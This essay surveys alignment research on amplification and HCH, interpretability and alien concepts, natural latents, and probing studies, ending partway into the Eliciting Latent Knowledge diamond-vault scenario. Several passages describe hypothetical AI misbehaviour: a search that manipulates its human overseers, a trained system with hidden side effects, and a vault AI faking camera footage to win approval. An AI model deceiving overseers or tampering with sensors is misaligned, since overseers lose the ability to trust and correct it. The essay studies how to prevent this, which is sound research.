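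Strong HCH partly answers this challenge by letting workers leave notes in the shared memory, so someone who knows no calculus can look up what earlier workers discovered about it. Human mathematicians also depend on other people's notes, but they spend years absorbing them before they add anything. The challenge therefore depends on whether looking things up can replace those years of study, which the one-day limit rules out. One reason for the limit is that developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month. Yudkowsky was less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he thought "could do nice things".

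Christiano replied that they disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and that he would like to settle it by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he proposed looking for simple tasks on which their predictions would differ. Language models have since been trained on text about Hessian-free optimization, so anyone trying the challenge on them now would have to pick an idea that wasn't in their training data.

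Yudkowsky also feared that a large enough team might in effect be searching for whatever wins its workers' approval, and that the search would find ways to manipulate them. Christiano answered that misalignment results from specific optimization pressures. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them into a more capable system without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers can still carry out a harmful search, and that amplification fails if the team can't improve without one. The need to avoid such searches makes the challenge harder to meet. Workers can in principle run any program, but they can't safely run a powerful one they don't understand, so they have to find steps they can follow.

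The two also discussed how much slower than its rivals a safe system could be and still compete. Yudkowsky said a slowdown of something like 20 to one might be tolerable, but not a million to one. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". By that standard, a conclusion that takes people billions of years of reflection to reach is useless unless distillation eliminates nearly all of the slowdown.

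### The translation objection

A fluent translator has seen many French phrases alongside their English equivalents and has learned to predict one from the other. They may only be able to use this skill on a whole sentence. If a team splits up the sentence so that nobody reads all of it, nobody can use the skill. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* credits this example to Wei Dai and accepts that translations would get worse. After enough splitting, the system might not know any French and would have to rely on advice such as consulting a dictionary.

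Christiano splits up even sentences that a person could easily read, for the sake of security. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Ten copies of a worker would all fall for the same argument, so he wants to break queries into pieces too simple to be an attack, and to check this by searching for attacks in advance. Ten people who each tried a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, could test about two million a year. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with a number like 10³⁰.

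To say when a piece is simpler than the whole, Christiano measures the complexity of a query Q by how unlikely it is to come up:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a certain random process produces Q. Half the time, this process picks a random query and then picks one of the sub-queries that arise in answering it. Suppose every query has 16 sub-queries. A sub-query then receives at least 1/2 × 1/16, or one thirty-second, of the probability of each query that leads to it. If more than 32 equally likely queries lead to it, it is more probable than any one of them, and therefore simpler. The question of when some event happened passes this test easily, because it comes up in questions about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu and much else.

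Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition, but it shows how splitting a query loses information. With 16 sub-queries, each one has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. In translation, the missing information may well be the context that shows which meaning of a word is right.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) calls someone restricted to very small inputs a low-bandwidth overseer. If there are between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ possible inputs, each can hold roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a crude greyscale image. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much as the time allows.

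A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only a finite number of different inputs, so a developer could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do a task should also doubt that an amplified low-bandwidth overseer could. In his view, the AI in such a system would learn from ways of reasoning that people had first worked out explicitly, rather than really learning to reason from people. He also warns readers who find the plan plausible because they picture high-bandwidth overseers not to count Christiano's confidence as further support, because Christiano is confident in the low-bandwidth version.

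Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) extends the objection well beyond languages. People also rely on tacit knowledge to work out what a request means and to help someone without taking control away from them. Dai expects overseers who see only fragments to interpret requests too literally without noticing. Christiano had suggested that a system could make up for lost skills by learning from outside sources, including human experts. Dai replied that the same problem recurs, since long exchanges might corrupt the expert and short ones would leave out much of what the expert knows. He also couldn't see what the system would gain over a model trained directly on such sources.

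Christiano replies that people can often break down perceptual judgments about images. He tried a game related to debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. In the game, a player supports the claim that a picture shows a cat by pointing to its ears, then to two lines that meet at a certain angle, and so on down to single pixels. He concluded that amplification could probably classify images, though he based this on only three informal rounds, which is weak evidence. Amplification would also classify images very differently from a person who just looks at the picture.

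In the discussion of Dai's post, Christiano also said that people can find a model comprehensible without understanding everything in it. The model can include bare regularities, such as "when X happens, Y seems to happen after". This helps a lot with translation, because a team could record how often one phrase has corresponded to another without explaining why. It helps less with alien concepts, because nobody can write down a regularity about X until they can say what X is.

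### Ascription universality

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define what it would take for a team of people to miss nothing that an unfamiliar computation knows. It compares a question-answering system A, such as an amplified team, with a computation C, such as a neural network together with its training. People learn what A believes by asking it. C may be unable to answer questions, so people can ascribe beliefs to it in any reasonable way. For instance, they might infer from a chess program's moves that it believes black will win a certain line of play. Roughly, A is "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any computation C, however people ascribe beliefs to C. No fixed system could achieve this, so A gets more resources when C is more complex, ideally only slightly more than C has.

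The definition of "better informed" takes the viewpoint of somebody who is judging the two. Let 𝔼 be that person's expectations, 𝔼¹ those of A and 𝔼² those of C. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Suppose A estimates a 2% chance that a bridge will fail and C estimates 30%. If A dominates C, someone who learns both estimates should settle on 2%, because they trust that A's estimate already reflects whatever led C to 30%.

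This is demanding because A can't dismiss a method merely for being obscure. C might search through many programs, find one that predicted past cases well and run it on a new case. The program's record is a reason to trust it, so A has to work out what it implies. If the program reasons from axioms, HCH can check that the axioms make the past observations likely, infer that the axioms are probably true and follow the deductions. The task is harder if the program simulates a room atom by atom and the question is about Alice, who is in the room. HCH then has to search for what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which links facts about atoms to facts about people.

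His example of alien reasoning is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large square table T, where row i and column i both represent the same yes-or-no property of the world, and the entry T(i, j) represents the chance that properties i and j both hold. The program applies constraints that any such table must satisfy. For example, if property i certainly holds, the chance of both i and j is the chance of j, so T(i, j) = T(j, j). The program then chooses the table with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table, among those that satisfy the constraints. Its forecast is the top-left entry of that table.

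If the forecasts are good, the other entries probably contain information too, but the rows have no labels, so HCH would have to work out what each one stands for. Christiano thought a careful enough reasoner could do this, because the right labels would explain both why the table satisfies its constraints and why its forecasts come true. He called this discussion "pretty speculative". He was tentatively optimistic about cases where one AI system designs another, because A could learn why the first system trusts the second. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

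The translation objection is also a problem for the definition. If the person judging has a skill that works only on large inputs, a team restricted to small inputs can't dominate everything that person knows. Christiano suggests judging such a team from a similarly impoverished viewpoint, but acknowledges that this risks assuming the viewpoint is good enough. In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, Dai said he saw no reason to trust it.

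### Experiments on splitting up tasks

The disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether people can find ways to split up hard problems. The 2018 toy experiments did not settle this, because Christiano and colleagues supplied the splitting rules themselves.

Ought set out to gather evidence on this through trials of what it called factored cognition, with human volunteers. Saunders gives a good example of what a trial would have to show: that people can solve a problem from a mathematics textbook when each has only 15 minutes with the book and none understands the material. He also notes that if high-bandwidth overseers fail, low-bandwidth ones will too.

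Such trials are awkward to run, because real people aren't copies of each other and they remember things. A worker who waits for the answer to a sub-question gets extra time to think, so Ought preferred to pass the task to a new worker at that point, with only the written notes. A bad decision by the worker at the top also spoils the whole answer. Ought considered letting workers inspect the entire tree for errors, but recognised that reasoning about a huge tree in small pieces might be as hard as solving the original problem that way.

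Language models are cheaper workers than people. In 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab used them to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The researchers had each model call work out a single move, and chose each move by a vote among several calls. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

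Without voting, 99.9% accuracy per step leaves effectively no chance of completing a million steps without an error. Suppose instead that each vote on a step is right 99% of the time, that errors are independent, and that voting continues until one answer leads by four votes. Even if all the wrong votes agree, the wrong answer wins only about once in 96 million steps, so the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 1%.

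However, the researchers supplied the solution method, and each call only had to apply it to the current position. The experiment is good evidence that a very long chain of tiny steps can be reliable, which removes one reason to doubt HCH. It is much weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's challenge because the models, like the three workers adding one to eleven, didn't have to discover how to split up the problem.

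### What amplification would still miss

By 2020, Christiano didn't find it very plausible that amplification could be a complete solution by itself, because he expected it to miss some inaccessible information. When Dai asked for examples, he described a system trained to say which action will leave people best placed to flourish over the long term. He said the only inaccessible fact that matters in this case is how well placed an action would really leave them, but this depends on many other facts, such as which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether somebody is manipulating them or their surroundings. Those facts may be inaccessible too, because a model's judgments about them may come from internal features supported only by trial and error. Christiano said that he hadn't become more pessimistic about amplification. He was trying to identify its hardest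 cases, and he suspected that the same cases would be hard for other approaches to alignment.

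## Whether stronger models move towards human concepts or away from them

Amplification would probably miss less if strong models mostly used concepts that people already have or could learn. There is some reason to hope they will, because people and models learn about the same world, and some ways of dividing it up may be more useful than others to anyone trying to predict it. But a model that has gone beyond human knowledge may have found divisions that work better than ours.

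### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a researcher known for interpreting neural networks, thinks that models move towards human concepts at some levels of ability and away from them at others. Hubinger described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but warned that everything in the post was his own interpretation of Olah. The view takes the form of a graph of how easily people can interpret a model's internals as the model gets stronger.

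1. Very simple models are easy to read. A linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs, has weights that anyone can inspect.
2. Somewhat stronger models are a mess. Olah's theory is that they don't have the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite track the real thing.
3. Models that are stronger still have room for the full concepts, and they become clearer until they reach about human level.
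4. Beyond human level, the concepts stay crisp but become "quite alien", and the models get harder to interpret again.

Olah's evidence for the third stage was that InceptionV1, an early image classifier, is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. The fourth stage was a hypothesis. Hubinger thought that if the graph is right, interpretability should be useful up to human level, but perhaps not very far past it.

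The graph has two regions where models are hard to interpret, one where their concepts are confused and one where their concepts are crisp but alien. People can't properly learn a confused concept because it has no clear boundaries, and fixing that takes a better model. A crisp alien concept does have definite boundaries, so researchers might find it, measure it and perhaps eventually learn it, but a better model will have more such concepts. An experiment that finds a model hard to interpret therefore doesn't show that it has alien concepts, unless there is some other reason to think the model is past the confused stage.

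Hubinger thought the final drop occurred because an unaided person was doing the interpreting. He found it plausible that with an amplified overseer, interpretability would keep rising, or at least level off somewhere high. This assumes that a team of people and assistants can grasp ideas that none of them could grasp alone, which Yudkowsky disputed with his Hessian-free challenge.

### Natural latents

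John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposes that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so very different minds that learn about the same world will end up with roughly the same ones. This natural abstraction hypothesis would explain why models become easier to understand as they improve. If it is right, most human concepts can be translated faithfully and fairly briefly into a strong AI's internal terms.

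Some everyday facts suggest that concepts converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers also find what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, regard such facts as ample evidence of convergence in practice, but they want conditions that guarantee a translation.

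They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, called a latent, and the two agents may use completely different ones. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once the value of Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Everything they have in common goes through Λ.
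- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For example, suppose a machine prints two cards. It picks one colour, red or blue, at random for both, then prints a separate random digit on each. The colour is a natural latent because you can learn it from either card, and once you know it, the digit on one card gives no information about the other card. Alice uses the colour as her latent. Bob uses everything on the first card, such as "red 7". His latent also accounts for the connection between the cards, but it isn't natural, because the second card gives no information about the 7.

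Anyone can get Alice's latent from Bob's by ignoring the digit. Wentworth and Lorell prove the general result that a natural latent is a function of every other latent that satisfies mediation. This is because X₁ and X₂ both contain the natural latent, and a mediator must contain all the information they share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the whole of either card as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her concept can be recovered from each card alone.

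Real examples of natural latents are approximate. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is close to a natural latent, because any reasonably large portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of it, and the detailed states of distant portions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a coin of unknown bias. Somebody flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch has more heads or more tails. The batches nearly always agree unless the bias is close to even. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits.

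These results are more reassuring about human concepts than about alien ones. If people are in Alice's position and an AI is in Bob's, any natural concept people have can be recovered from the AI's latents. But the AI's latents may include extra information, like the 7 on Bob's card, and the theorem doesn't help people understand it. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. It requires the two agents to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, although they can disagree about everything else. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the parts of the world that a superhuman model predicts better than people do.

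Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument that trained systems would often use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that carries everything X₁ and X₂ share, so representing it helps a system that has limited room for passing information along. It is also the largest variable that appears in both, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. The argument from limited room probably gets weaker as systems grow, because a system with room to spare can keep more than the smallest variable.

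### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looks for the smallest difference in belief that would account for most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he cites item 33 of Yudkowsky's list as the clearest statement of this. Wentworth writes that if he changed this one belief, a 99% chance of doom would seem entirely reasonable to him, because people can't reliably instruct a system if nothing in its internal terms corresponds to what their words mean. He gives perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about the hypothesis.

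Yudkowsky's reply was milder than item 33. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts to do with action, and much more in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the thinker. His example is "easy to understand", a concept that an AI with nothing like effort might not have. He thinks human values and corrigibility are both heavily reflective. He also guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed less about concepts than about whether machine learning can robustly point an AI in any intended direction. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed there, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either.

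Another participant in the discussion argued that a model can't predict people well without representing what they value, since their values affect what they do. This is a good point about any model that learns from human writing. But the same participant acknowledged that a model can represent human values without sharing them.

A more radical reply to Wentworth is that an excellent predictor might not use anything like human concepts, even for people. Suppose a model predicts a philosopher's next word by simulating the quantum fields in the philosopher's study. It gets every word right without representing a philosopher. The model still has to get words out of the fields, but training it to do so would not necessarily make it good at saying what people think, because it is rewarded only for matching the recorded words. It might learn to track the sound waves in one part of the room, or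 the contents of the computer memory that holds the text. These coincide with the philosopher's opinions during training, but may not once the model is in use, when there is no philosopher to compare it with and nobody to correct it.

The person who defended the example conceded that no real computer could run this simulation. A model with limited computing power has to summarise, which is what high-level concepts are for. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from a fellowship at the University of Chicago, similarly notes that calculating a cannonball's path takes much less computation with classical mechanics than with quantum mechanics. But the essay adds that such savings matter less to more advanced systems, and that a better concept can make a hard problem easy to compute. Limited computing power is therefore a reason to doubt that models will think in quantum fields, but not that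 they will have alien concepts.

The essay also suggests that the last stage of Olah's curve will differ between kinds of concept. Once a model has learned to pick out dogs by the features people use, there may be no better way to do it, so its concept of a dog need not become alien. But people have replaced their fundamental physics several times since the ancient Greeks, and the essay predicts that an AI beyond human level will continue to replace theoretical concepts like these. It also predicts new concepts in specialised domains that people create for a purpose, such as chess. Most of the relevant experiments concern vision and chess, and there is much less evidence about theoretical science, where the case for alien concepts is strongest.

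### Looking for human concepts in a chess model

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models. The model plays standard chess at about 2750 Elo, which is grandmaster level, without searching through future moves. Its input, a line of text describing the position followed by a move, passes through 18 layers.

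The researchers started from 1,500 positions that experts had labelled with strategic concepts, and used six of the concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the labels from the model's activations. In the simplest version, r is the list of activations at one layer, and the researchers look for a direction v such that the score vᵀr is higher for positions with the concept than for those without it. They test the probe on positions it hasn't seen, where guessing would be right about half the time.

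The best probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations, and that the representations useful for winning games diverge from those that match human thinking.

Their results show that six human concepts become harder to read in the later layers, but not that alien concepts replace them. The later layers are close to the output, where the network has to decide how good a move is, and it may discard a description of the position once it has used it. The later layers may also represent other familiar ideas that the researchers didn't test for, such as the fact that a move loses a rook.

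A probe's failure to find a concept doesn't show that the concept is missing. Lomasov and colleagues demonstrated this unintentionally. Two of their probes read only the activations at the move, and a third read the activations for the whole line of text. On standard chess, the third probe was right between 57% and 67% of the time, depending on the concept, while the better of the other two was right between 77% and 86% of the time. The third probe had access to everything the others did and could in principle have ignored the rest of the text, so it failed to extract information that was there. *Asking without Telling* (2020) reports a related problem with a method for probing language models that lets categories emerge instead of specifying them in advance. Categories that matched known ones, such as people or dates, were strong evidence that the model represented them, but the method could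 easily miss structure that was present.

Successful probes also have two limits. First, the information they detect may come straight from the input. For example, if the model's chosen move is to push the g-pawn, that move alone nearly gives away the concept "advancement of f/g/h pawns". A comparison with probes trained on the raw text, or on a network with random weights, would show how much of the early accuracy comes from the input. Second, a model may contain information it never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as they did with the direction for refusing requests in chat models.

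Lomasov and colleagues also tested the concepts on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in random places, so memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the best-performing type of probe, trained on standard chess and tested on each variant.

| Concept | Standard chess (%) | Chess960 (%) | Drop (points) |
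|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of a/b/c pawns | 83.29 | 76.53 | 6.76 |
| Advancement of f/g/h pawns | 84.60 | 75.83 | 8.77 |
| Center control | 77.19 | 72.91 | 4.28 |
| Knight outposts | 83.60 | 72.36 | 11.24 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.33 | 71.25 | 7.08 |
| Pawn play in the center | 85.68 | 74.59 | 11.09 |

The 18 drops across all three types of probe range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. Only four reach ten points, so the 10–20% drop given in the paper's summary is an overstatement. With so few positions per concept, chance alone could move a single figure by about five points.

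The researchers take the drop as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. That may be right, but it is nearly the opposite of the worry about alien concepts. The model plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so its human concepts are less readable where it is weaker. This fits the confused stage of Olah's curve at least as well as the alien one.

In standard chess, the model is better than almost all human players but not clearly better than the best, so it belongs near the peak of Olah's curve. The study also compares layers of one network, while the curve compares networks of different strength. A better test would be to train a series of chess models, from amateur strength to well beyond any grandmaster, and look for the same concepts in all of them. AlphaZero would be an obvious candidate for the top of the series, since researchers have already found concepts in it and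 taught them to grandmasters.

### Whether scale makes vision models easier to read

Olah's comparison of AlexNet with InceptionV1 suggested that better image classifiers have clearer concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether the trend continued. They compared nine networks, starting with InceptionV1 (which they call GoogLeNet). The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million.

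More than 1,900 people took part online, and between them they looked at 767 units, the individual components of a network that respond to particular things in an image. For each unit, people saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to choose correctly, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

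People were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs did slightly worse. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to interpret. The 80% figure also overstated how interpretable the networks were, because the two new images were the most extreme examples available. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested two of the networks with somewhat less extreme images, accuracy fell sharply. With artificial images designed to show what a unit responds to, accuracy fell almost to chance.

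This counts against a simple version of Olah's third stage, in which networks become clearer as they get better. But Zimmermann and colleagues examined units one at a time, which they acknowledge assumes that each feature has its own unit. If a network spreads its concept of a dog over a hundred units, each unit may look meaningless even though the concept is ordinary. The networks were also at or below human level at classifying images, so the results provide little evidence about the fourth stage.

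### Whether more accurate vision models see as people do

A model can be hard to interpret and still respond to images much as people do, so researchers have also measured the resemblance directly. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared image classifiers with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. They fitted a linear model to predict the neurons' responses from a network's activations, then tested it on recordings left out of the fitting.

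For years, better classifiers were also better at predicting the neurons, until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. By then, the best ones explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. As accuracy rose further, the best prediction scores fell. Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal with a second set of recordings and several hundred networks. Of those networks, 111 (about 30%) had human-level accuracy and four (1%) were better than people. One of those four, released in 2023, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

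The turning point at 70% is earlier than Olah's curve predicts, since people are more accurate than that. There is also very little evidence about what happens beyond human level, because only four of the networks are superhuman and all four belong to one family.

In a third comparison, people played a game in which they marked the parts of a photograph that mattered most for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these marks with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that best matched people accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps, and more accurate networks matched people much less well. These more accurate networks had begun to rely on cues such as background textures, watermarks and labels.

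This divergence is disappointing for anyone who wants to understand vision in the brain. It is weaker evidence of alien concepts, because a network that identifies an object by its watermark is using a familiar concept for a purpose that people wouldn't have thought of, and a person who sees the map can tell what it is doing. Linsley and colleagues do describe some of the networks' strategies as inscrutable, so watermarks may not explain all of it. They also found that the divergence is not inevitable, since networks trained to rely on the parts of the image that people had marked became better at predicting the monkeys' neurons as well.

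Other studies disagree about the fall. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. As the networks grew, their match with neurons levelled off, but their match with behaviour kept improving. Gokce and Schrimpf predict that the behavioural match would become nearly perfect at large enough scales. A network's outputs can therefore become more human without its internals doing so.

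Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, found that larger vision models match the brain more closely. The researchers, most of whom are based at Meta, studied Meta's DINOv3 models, which learn from images without labels. They trained several sizes in the same way and used each one to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. The average correlation with brain activity rose from 0.096 for the smallest model, with 21 million parameters, to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion, an increase of about 11% for a model more than 50 times as large. The gains were greatest in higher-level areas of the brain. During training, the largest model came to match the early visual areas first, and the prefrontal areas only after much more training.

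According to Raugel and colleagues, models of this kind match or outperform people on some visual tasks, so their results are hard to reconcile with a general fall in resemblance at human level. But the studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Linsley and colleagues used data from monkeys' neurons and networks that all ended their training by classifying ImageNet photographs, while Raugel and colleagues used scans of human brains and models that had never trained on labels. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) points out that the models compared with people typically differ in training objective, architecture, data and scale all at once, which makes it unclear what produces a resemblance. A fall in resemblance as accuracy rises may therefore come from the methods developers used to raise accuracy rather than from the accuracy itself.

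Two studies tested more basic aspects of vision, and neither found that stronger models match people better. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) paired 25 photographs with distorted copies, using 24 kinds of distortion at five levels of strength, for a total of 3,000 pairs. People had rated how different each pair looked. The study measured the distance between each model's internal representations of the two images, and checked whether these distances ranked the pairs in the same order as the ratings. Larger and more accurate models matched people less well. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025), which tested the perception of contrast, found no relation between a model's match with people and its complexity or its performance on higher-level tasks.

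Neither result has much to do with concepts. A good classifier should recognise a dog in a blurred photograph, and it can do so by representing the blurred and sharp versions almost identically. The distances between its representations will then not match people's ratings of the blur, even if its concept of a dog is the same as theirs.

### Whether models converge on the same representations

If the world favours certain concepts, different models should become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that this is happening, and called their idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. They compare photographs and sentences to those shadows, and hypothesize that networks trained on either converge on the same statistical model of the reality behind both. Wentworth and Lorell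 cite this work as evidence that concepts converge.

The measure of similarity has to work for models that share no units and may not even take the same kind of input. Huh and colleagues use nearest neighbours. They take a set of items, such as pictures with captions, and give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item i, they list the k items that the vision model represents most similarly, N₁(i), and the k items that the language model represents most similarly, N₂(i). The score is the average overlap between the lists:

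similarity = average over i of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k.

Suppose there are 1,000 items, k is ten, and one item is a beagle on a beach. If three other items appear on both models' lists for the beagle, its overlap is 0.3. Two unrelated models would average about 0.01, because a random list of ten has about a 1% chance of including any particular item. A score of 0.1 would be ten times the chance level, but on average nine of an item's ten neighbours would still differ. A rising score therefore shows that models are becoming more alike, but they may still be very different.

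The measure also can't show which features put two items close together. Two models might both place beagles near spaniels, one because their ears look alike and the other because they tend to appear in similar gardens. This difference matters to an overseer who wants to know what a model's decision depends on.

Similar data could also produce the same convergence. People choose what to photograph and what to mention in captions, and models trained on this material may come to share concepts because the material reflects those choices. Raugel and colleagues tested a related possibility by training three copies of one model on ten million images each, using ordinary photographs for one copy, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. They compared the copies with human brains, not with each other. The type of image affected the match independently of model size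 and amount of training, and the best matches came from the largest models trained on the most photographs of the human world. Part of the resemblance between models and people therefore comes from having seen similar things. A model that learned mainly from telescope images or protein measurements would be less likely to share our concepts.

Even complete convergence among models wouldn't settle whether they will use alien concepts, because Huh and colleagues' measure compares models only with each other. If people already have the best concepts for predicting the world, strong models will converge on those. But if better concepts exist, strong models may converge on them instead, becoming more similar to each other and less similar to us. Both outcomes are compatible with the broad form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows for natural concepts that no person has thought of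 yet. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to measure the similarity between models and people in areas where the models are clearly ahead.

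## What follows if an amplified system uses concepts its overseers lack

Suppose amplification works better than its critics expect, and a very large team of people and assistants designs something that no member could understand. The team as a whole would then be reasoning with a concept that none of its members holds. This would answer the worry that an amplified system can't compete, but it would also weaken the main reason for trusting the system, which was that people understood and approved its steps.

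### Whether a whole inherits the alignment of its parts

In the 2018 discussion that MIRI published, Yudkowsky makes this point with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined someone who speaks only English answering Chinese messages by following rules for manipulating the symbols, and argued that this doesn't amount to understanding Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. But then the person has no influence over what the system says. If the messages are restaurant orders, the person can't use them to order the food they like.

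Yudkowsky called Christiano's large teams a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argues that an agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands. Letting workers depart from the rules when they see fit doesn't help, because someone who doesn't understand a calculation can't tell whether it serves a good purpose.

Ordinary bureaucracies have a milder form of this problem. A clerk may stamp forms for a harmful policy because nobody has shown them the policy, but they could understand it if they read it. Showing them the policy wouldn't help if it depended on a concept they couldn't learn.

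Christiano's guarantee is supposed to come from building up the system's abilities from safe agents without ever adding harmful optimization. The argument works like a proof by induction, so it could hold even at stages where no single worker understands the whole.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so every step has to be very reliable. If each of 50 steps had an independent 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that all of them did would be about 61%.

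### Informed oversight

A step can go wrong during distillation, because training rewards only what the trainers measure. In Yudkowsky's example, a program is trained to solve a Rubik's Cube. Trainers can easily count the cubes it solves and the moves it takes, but its score would be the same if it also manipulated the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. It is much easier to train a system to do X than to ensure that it does X and nothing else, which Yudkowsky calls the "X-and-only-X" problem.

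An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would have that person's aims and no others, but Christiano doesn't think exact imitation is plausible. An imitation that people can't distinguish from the original wouldn't be enough, because it could still have any side effect that people can't detect.

Christiano relies instead on what he calls informed oversight, in which a smarter agent oversees a weaker one and uses some access to its thinking to tell whether an action has a harmful side effect that the weaker agent was optimising for. For example, the network that chooses actions could share its weights with a second network that explains them. Christiano also wants separate techniques for finding situations in which an agent would behave especially badly. He said that if he were persuaded that either part was impossible, he would be largely convinced that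 he was doomed.

The overseer has to find whatever information the weaker agent used, understand it and recognise the harm. Amplification is meant to provide an overseer that can do this, because the team should be smarter than the model that learns to imitate it. That is plausible if the model learns only from the team's answers, but less so if it also trains on data that the team can't fully interpret, as the retina network did. The team could then be smarter than the model in most respects and still lack the concept it needs. An explanation from the second network would help only if the team had reason to believe it.

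### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) isolate this last difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches alignment theory. They ask how to train a model to report what it knows when its overseers can't check.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical vault that holds a diamond and has so many sensors and machines that no person can operate it. An AI system runs the vault using a predictor, which takes the first part of a camera's video and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would rate highly.

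Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture. The predicted video would show a diamond on its pedestal, so people would approve the action. But the predictor must have represented the tampering in some way to predict the false picture correctly. Extra cameras would help against simple tricks, but a more capable system might fool them all.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. They might let a weak AI run the vault, for instance, so that any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

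- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
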